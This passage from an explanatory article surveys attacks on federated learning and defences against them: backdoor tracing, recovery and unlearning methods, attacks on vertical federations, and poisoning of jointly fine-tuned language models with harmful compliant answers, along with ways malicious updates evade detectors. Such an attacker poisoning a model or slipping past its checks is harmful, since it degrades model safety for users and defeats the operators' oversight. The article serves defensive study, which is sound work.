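| Other hospitals | −1 | −1 | not considered |

The server groups clients with similar scores and keeps only the groups whose average first score is positive. It then compares each remaining group's ratio with a threshold, which is the ratio for all the remaining groups combined, here (1 + 9)/(8 + 6) = 0.71. The attacker's ratio is below the threshold and that of the hospital with many benign scans is above it, so the server flags only the attacker.

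The threshold is an average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group will always be at or below it. If an error wasn't caused by an attack, the server could therefore accuse honest clients. To guard against this, the researchers propose checking whether the two scores differ clearly. This check correctly recognised 48 of 50 errors caused by an attack and 49 of 50 ordinary errors.

The tests of FLForensics used five datasets and three targeted attacks, usually with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The method classified 95% to 100% of the clients correctly. It flagged at most 3.8% of the honest clients and missed at most 12.5% of the malicious ones.

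Malicious clients are harder to trace when they attack less often. When they attacked in a random 20% of rounds, FLForensics missed 35% of them, and their backdoor still worked on 20% of inputs with the trigger. The researchers consider such an attack much less effective, but a hospital could hardly accept a model that misread one in five scans with the trigger. FLForensics also doesn't work for untargeted attacks, because no particular input stands out as the attacker's target.

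The method needed only 3 to 22 gigabytes of storage in the tests. Its groups had to contain at least seven clients, so small federations would need to adapt it. The operator should treat the result as a reason for an audit, because the tests provide no evidence about a federation with five or six members.

### Training again without the client

The surest way to remove a client's influence is to train a new model from scratch without it. In its least complete tracing of an attack on the photographs, FLForensics missed two of 20 malicious clients. Retraining without the clients it accused still reduced the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs rose slightly, from 81.9% to 82.8%.

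Retraining requires every remaining client to repeat its work. Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025) also point out in *FedUP* that clients can't safely use the compromised model in the meantime. Six hospitals with a small model may lose only a few days, but a federation whose large model took months to train could be tempted to keep using a model it no longer trusts.

Continuing to train the existing model without the attacker takes less computation but is less reliable. Honest updates may gradually overwrite the damage, but some backdoors that Dao and colleagues tested still worked after almost 300 rounds of honest training. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) notes that updates sent during certain critical periods of training can have unusually lasting effects.

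If the operator knows when the attack began, the server can return to an earlier model. Crab, the method in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), stores information from only selected rounds and returns to a model that the malicious clients had not yet affected much. This saves little retraining if a client was malicious from the first round.

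Nguyen and Pham shorten retraining by using only some of the remaining clients. The server gives priority to clients whose past updates agreed with the shared model but differed from those of the removed client. In their tests, this reduced communication by about 69% and computation by 57% to 61% compared with full retraining. A federation of five has few clients to leave out, and the selection could again exclude a hospital with unusual patients.

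### Estimating what honest clients would have sent

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, developed a way to retrain with much less work for the clients. The server stores the shared model and all updates from every round. After removing the malicious clients, it starts again from the original random model and estimates what each remaining client would now send:

estimated update = old update + H · (new shared model − old shared model)

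As in FLDetector, H describes how updates change with the model. Suppose a hospital sent an update of 0.10 for a parameter that stood at 0.50. In the same round of the new training run, that parameter stands at 0.40. If H is −0.5, the server estimates the hospital's update as 0.10 + (−0.5) × (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.15.

FLDetector uses one H for all clients, but Cao and colleagues found that recovery needs a separate H for each client, or the resulting model may do little better than random guessing. The server works out each H by comparing the client's old updates with new ones that the client computes. It requests these new updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, the last five rounds, and whenever an estimated update looks too large. Over 2,000 rounds, clients compute updates in about 222 rounds, or 11%, plus any extra requests.

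In one test, 40 of 100 clients planted a backdoor that worked every time. Both FedRecover and full retraining reduced its success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on ordinary handwritten digits. FedRecover saved the clients 88% of the work. Under an untargeted attack, it saved less when the clients' data differed more, because more estimates looked abnormal.

FedRecover also tolerated imperfect detection. Missed attackers could poison the rounds that used real updates, but the final model was usually as accurate as one retrained with the same attackers still present. The exception was plain averaging when the server missed 40% or more of the attackers. Wrongly removing up to half of the honest clients didn't widen the accuracy gap between the recovered and retrained models. The retrained model had also lost those clients' data, so this result doesn't show that removing them was harmless.

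The server does more work in exchange. The 88% covers only the clients' computing and communication, which matter most when the clients are phones. Organisations have more computing power, so they should also count the server's time.

### Removing the damage directly

Federated unlearning methods remove a client's influence from a trained model, ideally without full retraining. Organisations can also use them when an honest member leaves and wants its data's influence removed. Removing an attacker's influence is harder because organisations can't expect the attacker to help.

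*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FAUN, a method that starts from the poisoned model. FAUN averages each malicious client's last ten updates and uses a small clean dataset to find the most harmful update close to that average. The server subtracts the result from the model for ten rounds while the remaining clients train. Those clients then continue training normally, for a total of 50 rounds.

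The table shows results from a test on handwritten digits with 20 clients, six of which had planted a backdoor. The backdoor originally worked 99.8% of the time. FedEraser is an older method that adjusts stored updates using some new training.

| Method | Time | Backdoor success afterwards | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 406 s | 0.3% | 97.8% |
| FAUN | 124 s | 0.5% | 97.3% |
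| Crab | 338 s | 0.8% | 93.7% |
| FedEraser | 490 s | 1.1% | 91.8% |
| FedRecover | 744 s | 0.5% | 90.4% |

FedRecover took longer than full retraining here, probably because the server's calculations took more time than the clients saved. FAUN was the fastest and came closest to the retrained model. However, its published formulas subtract the malicious updates in the same direction as ordinary training does, which would repeat the attack instead of undoing it, so they are worth checking before using the method. FAUN would probably also fail if the attacker behaved honestly for ten rounds before the server caught it, because the stored updates would then contain no trace of the attack.

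FedUP, a method by Romandini and colleagues, removes individual connections from the neural network. The server compares the last models sent by honest and malicious clients, finds large parameters that differ most between the two groups, and sets them to zero. The remaining clients then train for a few rounds to repair the model.

One test of FedUP had five clients, two of them malicious, with mildly uneven data (α = 1). The attackers planted a backdoor in a photograph classifier. FedUP zeroed 5% of the parameters it could prune, and after two more rounds of training the backdoor's success rate fell from 93% to 5%. Full retraining took 40 rounds and reached 4%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75% to 73%. Across all tests with malicious clients, FedUP needed one to four rounds, compared with 19 to 75 for retraining.

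These results are somewhat optimistic because Romandini and colleagues report them for the share of parameters that worked best in each setting. They also warn that, when clients' data differ, the deleted parameters may contain knowledge that only one client supplied. Removing a backdoor could therefore also remove what the model learned about a rare disease from a single hospital. An attacker might also try to trigger removal repeatedly to disrupt training, so FedUP limits how often the server can run it.

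### What can remain after removal

Stopping a backdoor does not always restore the correct answers. A method in *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) reduced a backdoor's success on handwritten digits from 100% to 10.1%. But the model correctly classified only 57.4% of the digits with the trigger, compared with 99.1% for the benchmark model. In a hospital, such errors could be dangerous even though the attacker no longer controls them.

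Backdoor tests of removal are also easy to pass. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) points out that a trigger usually has nothing to do with the rest of the data, so a method can erase it without removing the client's other influence. In a *HermesHFL* (2026) test, five removal strategies all reduced a backdoor's success rate to below 1%, so the test could barely distinguish between them.

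False labels are harder to separate from what honest clients taught the model. If an attacker mislabelled some tumours but labelled its other scans correctly, much of its influence overlaps with that of the other hospitals. Even a model that has never seen a client's data may do well on it. In *FedCARE* (2026), a model retrained without one client still reached 78.6% accuracy on the data to be forgotten. Removal should therefore be judged by comparing the model with one retrained without the client, not by whether accuracy on the forgotten data falls to zero.

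The distance between the repaired model's parameters and those of a retrained model can provide further evidence. *Asynchronous Federated Unlearning with Invariance Calibration for Medical Imaging* (2026) measured both this distance and the response to a backdoor. But a federation that has a retrained model no longer needs the repaired one. In practice, a federation would have to test the method in a simulation beforehand and trust that the real attack was similar to the simulated one.

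### Records the server needs

A federation has to choose its recovery method before an attack, because most methods depend on stored data:

| Method | What the server must have kept | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | training settings | all remaining clients |
| Nguyen and Pham's client selection | a summary of each client's past updates to the last layer | some of the remaining clients |
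| FLForensics | models and updates from checkpoints | one input that the attack affected |
| FedRecover | models and updates from every round | occasional training by clients |
| FAUN | the malicious clients' last updates | a small clean dataset |
| FedUP | all clients' models from the last round | a few rounds of training |

Storage is rarely the main problem. A model with 11.2 million parameters takes up about 45 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. With ten hospitals and 500 rounds, the updates and shared models that FedRecover stores would total about 246 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

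Privacy is a bigger concern, because anyone who steals the stored updates can try to reconstruct patients' data from them. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen if an attacker breaks into the server after training. The operator can reduce the risk by encrypting the updates and deleting them after an agreed period, but a backdoor discovered after the deletion would be harder to trace. With secure aggregation, the server never has the individual updates, so full retraining is the only method in the table that would work without changes.

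Repairing the shared model also doesn't affect copies that members have already installed. The operator has to tell every member which versions to replace, and hospitals may need to review diagnoses made with those versions. An expelled member may still have a copy. The federation can forbid its use by contract but has no technical way to delete it.

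## What changes in vertical federated learning and in language-model fine-tuning?

The defences described so far assume that all clients train the same model on the same kind of record, so the server can compare their updates. In vertical federated learning, clients hold different facts about the same people, and the server can't directly compare what they send. When organisations fine-tune a language model together, the server can compare their updates, but a malicious update may look much like an honest one.

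### Different facts about the same customers

Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will default, and a retailer knows what many of the same people buy (the values are invented):

| Customer | Income (bank) | Late payments (bank) | Monthly purchases (retailer) | Returned goods (retailer) | Defaulted (bank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €2,900 | 0 | €410 | 1 | no |
| 2 | €3,400 | 3 | €950 | 6 | yes |

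The hospitals in earlier sections each held complete rows of such a table, whereas the bank and the retailer each hold some of its columns. The bank also has the labels, so it acts as the server. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, describe how such a federation trains a neural network:

1. The members find the customers they have in common, using a cryptographic protocol that keeps the rest of their customer lists private.
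2. For each batch of customers, the bank and the retailer run their own columns through their own "bottom models". Each bottom model turns a customer's data into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. The retailer sends its embedding to the bank. The bank puts the two embeddings side by side, and its "top model" predicts whether the customer will default.
4. The bank compares the prediction with the label and corrects the top model. It also tells the retailer how a change in its embedding would have affected the error, and the retailer uses this to correct its bottom model.

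To assess a new loan application, the bank repeats steps 2 and 3. The retailer therefore takes part in every prediction and can tamper with the result even if it behaved honestly during training.

The bank can't detect tampering by comparing the two embeddings. The first number in its own embedding might reflect income and the first number in the retailer's might reflect spending on groceries, so the distance between the embeddings, or their median, means nothing. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) adds that clients use different bottom models, which leaves "no consistent standard for comparison". According to Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, most real designs for vertical federations have only two participants, and none has more than four.

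Excluding a client is also harder. If the bank expels the retailer, it loses two columns and the top model no longer receives the input it needs, whereas a federation of hospitals that expels a member loses only rows and the others can keep using the model. Zhao and colleagues note that expelling a member typically means rebuilding the whole system, so they prefer defences that reduce an attack's effect to ones that only detect it.

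### Attacks during training and prediction

VILLAIN, a 2023 attack, plants a backdoor without changing any labels. According to *VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024), the attacker infers which customers belong to its target class, such as reliable borrowers, and adds a fixed pattern to their embeddings during training. The top model learns to associate the pattern with reliable borrowers, so the attacker can later get an unreliable borrower classified as reliable by adding the pattern to that borrower's embedding.

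Cho and colleagues tested the VILLAIN attack on five datasets with four clients, one of them malicious. The attack succeeded 46% to 97% of the time when the attacker had to infer the labels, and at least 97% of the time when the attacker knew them.

Pang and colleagues studied an attack that doesn't interfere with training. It uses an adversarial dominating input, which fixes the prediction almost regardless of what the other clients send. Suppose the bank approves a loan if b + 2r is above zero, where b and r are the bank's and the retailer's embeddings (each a single number here). If b lies between −1 and 1, and r normally lies between −0.4 and 0.4, both clients influence the decision. But if the retailer sends 0.6, the total lies between 0.2 and 2.2, and the bank approves every loan.

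The attacker may also do this for money. Some federations pay clients according to how much their data contributed to each prediction, so a client that dominates the result collects most of the payment. On handwritten digits, 33.9% of the attacker's altered inputs passed a 95% threshold for domination, compared with none of those made with an older technique for fooling image classifiers. An automated search of three types of vertical system found 2,320 dominating inputs in 92 hours.

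### Checking whether the embeddings fit together

The server can't compare embeddings directly, but it can learn which ones normally occur together. A customer with a high income, for example, may tend to have a certain pattern of purchases. VFLIP, the defence Cho and colleagues designed, uses these relationships:

1. After training, the server trains another network on the clients' embeddings. This network learns to predict one client's embedding from another's.
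2. For each new customer, the server uses every other client's embedding in turn to predict client i's, and measures how far each prediction is from what client i sent.
3. Each distance above a threshold counts as a vote against client i. The threshold is the average distance in the training data plus two to two and a half standard deviations.
4. If the votes exceed half the number of clients, the server discards client i's embedding. It then reconstructs all the embeddings from the ones it kept and makes its prediction.

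Suppose the average distance is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so a threshold two standard deviations above the average is 1.4. If one of four clients sends an embedding at distances of 1.6, 1.9 and 2.1 from the three predictions, it gets three votes and the server discards the embedding. This can expose VILLAIN because the attacker added its pattern only to reliable borrowers during training, so the pattern looks out of place on an unreliable borrower.

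Cho and colleagues report that VFLIP reduced the average success rate of VILLAIN and a similar attack from 84.4% to 7.6%. With one attacker among four clients, ordinary accuracy fell by about 2% to 3%. VFLIP also worked with three attackers among eight clients, though accuracy fell slightly further. An attacker who knew about the defence could mislead the second network by adding the pattern to other customers' data during training, but this weakened the backdoor.

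However, the voting rule can't work with only two clients. It requires more than one vote, and a retailer that works only with the bank can get at most one. The bank could still reconstruct the embeddings, but it could never identify the retailer's as malicious.

### When realistic data replaces split photographs

Most tests of attacks on vertical federated learning use photographs cut into pieces, with one piece for each client. Zhao and colleagues instead collected five datasets whose columns came from different sources. They repeated nine attacks and eight defences on these datasets and on CIFAR-10 photographs, with common training settings.

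VILLAIN did much worse than in the tests by Cho and colleagues. Its success rate on the photographs was 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Other attacks remained effective on some data. The table gives results in per cent for a vehicle classification dataset with two clients and three classes, averaged over all the attacks. The last column shows how often the model correctly classified inputs containing the attacker's trigger.

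| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success | Correct despite trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 73.7 | 35.7 |
| VFLIP | 22.4 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| VFLMonitor | 62.5 | 29.0 | 31.8 |
| GBD | 81.1 | 37.6 | 32.1 |
| Noise added to what the server returns | 82.7 | 57.2 | 53.7 |

VFLIP reduced the attacks' success rate to about chance, but the model then did worse than guessing on ordinary inputs. VFLIP's voting rule can't flag anyone when there are only two clients, so its reconstruction step probably caused the loss of accuracy. GBD, which looks for triggers at prediction time, preserved ordinary accuracy much better, but the model still misclassified about two thirds of the inputs with a trigger.

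Zhao and colleagues also found that the effective attacks were easy to detect. They scored how much each embedding differed from normal ones, and when an attack worked well, the scores separated malicious from clean embeddings almost perfectly. This check doesn't require the server to compare clients with each other. But *Is the Trigger Essential?* reports that detection based on the size of embeddings was insufficient against its own attack, which needs no trigger, on complex datasets.

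All nine attacks require some knowledge of the prediction task, such as a labelled example or access to the model's predictions. Zhao and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic because the client with the labels doesn't have to tell the others what it is predicting. That may protect a large federation whose server keeps the task secret, but a retailer that sells data for loan decisions probably knows what the data is for and may know a few people who defaulted.

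### Fine-tuning a language model together

Organisations can adapt an existing language model to their needs by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. A model may have billions of parameters, so clients often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze each original matrix W₀ and train two small matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

W = W₀ + B·A

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they have 65,536 entries, about 0.4% as many as W₀. Clients send the server only A and B.

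Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama2-7B with seven honest clients and three malicious ones. The honest clients trained on ordinary conversations. The malicious clients poisoned their data with harmful requests paired with answers that complied, taken from a public dataset or written by another language model. The table gives the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a language model judge rated safe.

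| Method | Public unsafe data | Generated unsafe data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| Plain average | 26.0 | 11.4 |
| Median | 23.9 | 13.7 |
| Krum | 27.9 | 16.7 |
| FoolsGold | 25.0 | 12.1 |
| DnC | 25.4 | 12.1 |
| Safety training, examples from another model | 84.2 | 83.1 |
| Safety training, examples from the model itself | 72.9 | 72.7 |

The robust rules and detectors barely helped, but the test put them at a disadvantage because the server selected only three of the ten clients in each round. At least two of the three were malicious in 18% of the possible selections (22 of 120). A cross-silo federation would normally use all ten clients, which would keep the attackers in the minority.

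But the updates themselves were also hard to tell apart. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues compared the updates from all ten clients, four of them malicious, and found no separate groups. Krum gave no weight to two of the honest clients. The researchers attribute the similarity to honest and malicious clients both teaching the model to answer a request in detail instead of refusing it.

### Repairing the model instead of finding the attacker

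The method that worked was safety training, which repairs the shared model without trying to identify the malicious clients. After the last round, the server fine-tuned the model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, some pairing harmful requests with safe responses and others pairing ordinary requests with helpful answers. When another language model supplied the examples, the repaired model was safer than the one trained without an attack, and its helpfulness score hardly changed. But when the shared model wrote the examples itself, helpfulness fell from 4.14 to 3.73 in the test with public unsafe data.

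This works because the server's operator knows what a safe response looks like and can produce examples of it. False advice about a rare disease that only one hospital treats would be harder to repair, since the operator might not know it was wrong.

Safety training might also fail to undo an attack that makes the model refuse too many requests. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients trained a model to refuse requests involving chosen groups, such as men or lawyers. General examples of refusing harmful requests wouldn't necessarily correct this bias.

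In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with unsafe data on newer models and again found that older defences failed. When three of ten clients were malicious, the share of safe responses from Llama3.1-8B fell from 75.8% to 14.8%. Multi-Krum raised it to only 20.6%, and FLAME to only 18.5%.

The server can recognise malicious updates with a simple classifier, which it trains before the federation starts on LoRA updates from clean and unsafe data. The classifier uses the direction in which the LoRA matrix B has changed in the model's first layer to estimate the probability that the data was unsafe. It can succeed where comparisons between clients fail because it was trained on examples of unsafe updates.

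In the most effective version, each client also trains a second set of LoRA matrices, which the server uses only for detection. These matrices never become part of the shared model, so changes in that model don't make the classifier less accurate. If the classifier flags a fraction ρ of a client's training steps, the server multiplies the client's weight by (1 − ρ)⁷. A client with three of ten steps flagged keeps about 8% of its weight, and an honest client with one of ten steps wrongly flagged would lose about half.

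The share of safe responses rose to 77.1%, slightly above the level without an attack, and was still 75.4% with five of the ten clients malicious. But the classifier had learned from different examples in the same unsafe datasets that the attackers used, so the result may not carry over to a new kind of attack. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may work poorly on a different language model, and that clients must start from the same random values used to train the classifier. A malicious client that controls its own software could also train the second set of matrices on clean data and pass the test.

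Detecting malicious clients is less useful when small amounts of poisoned data are spread across many honest clients. *ProtegoFed* (2026) therefore filters individual training examples. On one set of questions, when no trigger was present, the model's accuracy was at most one percentage point lower than with no defence.

### Finding clients that don't share a common structure

In *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*, He, Chen and Feng (2026) present a method called CLAIR. They assume that honest clients have the same or nearly the same A, but different B. Roughly, A determines which features of the input the added matrices respond to, and B determines how they respond. They call every client that doesn't fit this pattern "contaminated", including an honest one with an unrelated task.

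The server does the following:

1. It subtracts every two clients' fine-tuned matrices from each other. This removes W₀, so the server doesn't need to know the original model.
2. It separates the differences into a part that many pairs share and a part that appears only in some pairs. From the first part, it estimates the directions that A covers.
3. For each pair, it measures how much of the difference lies outside those directions. The result should be close to zero if both clients are honest.
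4. It keeps a client if this value is small for at least half of its pairs.
5. It improves the matrices of the clients it kept by averaging them outside the shared directions. Inside those directions, each client keeps its own values.

In an invented example, W₀ is (5, 5) and three honest clients change only the first number, sending (6, 5), (7, 5) and (4, 5). A contaminated client sends (6, 8). Each honest client's second number matches that of two of the other three clients, but the contaminated client's matches none, so the server excludes that client.

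A client that sent (−20, 5) would pass. It wouldn't directly harm the other clients in this example, because each client keeps its own first number and the server averages only the second. In practice, it could still distort the server's estimate of the shared directions.

He and colleagues prove that CLAIR recovers the shared directions exactly if the data contains no noise. With noise, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K as the number of clients K grows, and the probability of identifying exactly the right clients approaches one. The main conditions for identifying them are:

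- Honest clients are in the majority.
- Honest clients share the directions in A closely enough, and their versions of B differ enough to reveal them.
- Every contaminated client differs from every honest one outside the shared directions, by clearly more than the estimation error.
- No pair of clients dominates the shared part of the differences, and few enough pairs include a contaminated client.

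The last condition is demanding for a small federation. The theorems require

√(μ·r·s/G) < ab/(1 + a)²

where r is the rank, G is the number of client pairs and s is how many of them include a contaminated client. The constant μ is at least 1, and a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side is always below 1/4. A single contaminated client is in 2/K of the pairs, which means K must exceed 32·r. Even at rank 1, the guarantee therefore needs at least 33 clients.

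CLAIR may still work with fewer clients, and He and colleagues' experiments used only 5 to 20. In simulations with linear models, 40% of the clients were contaminated. CLAIR found at least 99% of the contaminated clients with the two smaller matrix sizes. With the largest matrices, 50 by 50, it found only 75% to 80%, but the reported accuracy implies that it flagged no honest clients.

The language-model test was also small. Nine honest clients and one contaminated client fine-tuned a model with two attention blocks, the components that relate different parts of a text to each other. The task was to continue a sequence of letters that had appeared earlier in the input. The contaminated client trained on a mismatched version of the task rather than on unsafe instructions, so the test doesn't show whether CLAIR would catch the attackers that Ye and colleagues studied.

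CLAIR identified the contaminated client correctly, but with different detection thresholds for similar and varied honest clients (0.5 and 0.01). A real server would have to choose a threshold without knowing which kind of federation it had. The table gives the honest clients' average accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Similar honest clients | Varied honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 78.3 | 77.8 |
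| Plain average of all ten | 62.9 | 76.0 |
| Plain average of the nine honest clients | 79.2 | 77.0 |
| CLAIR | 78.5 | 77.9 |

CLAIR avoided the damage that plain averaging caused, but clients gained only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points over training alone. When the honest clients differed from one another, plain averaging would have left them worse off than training alone, even with a perfect detector.
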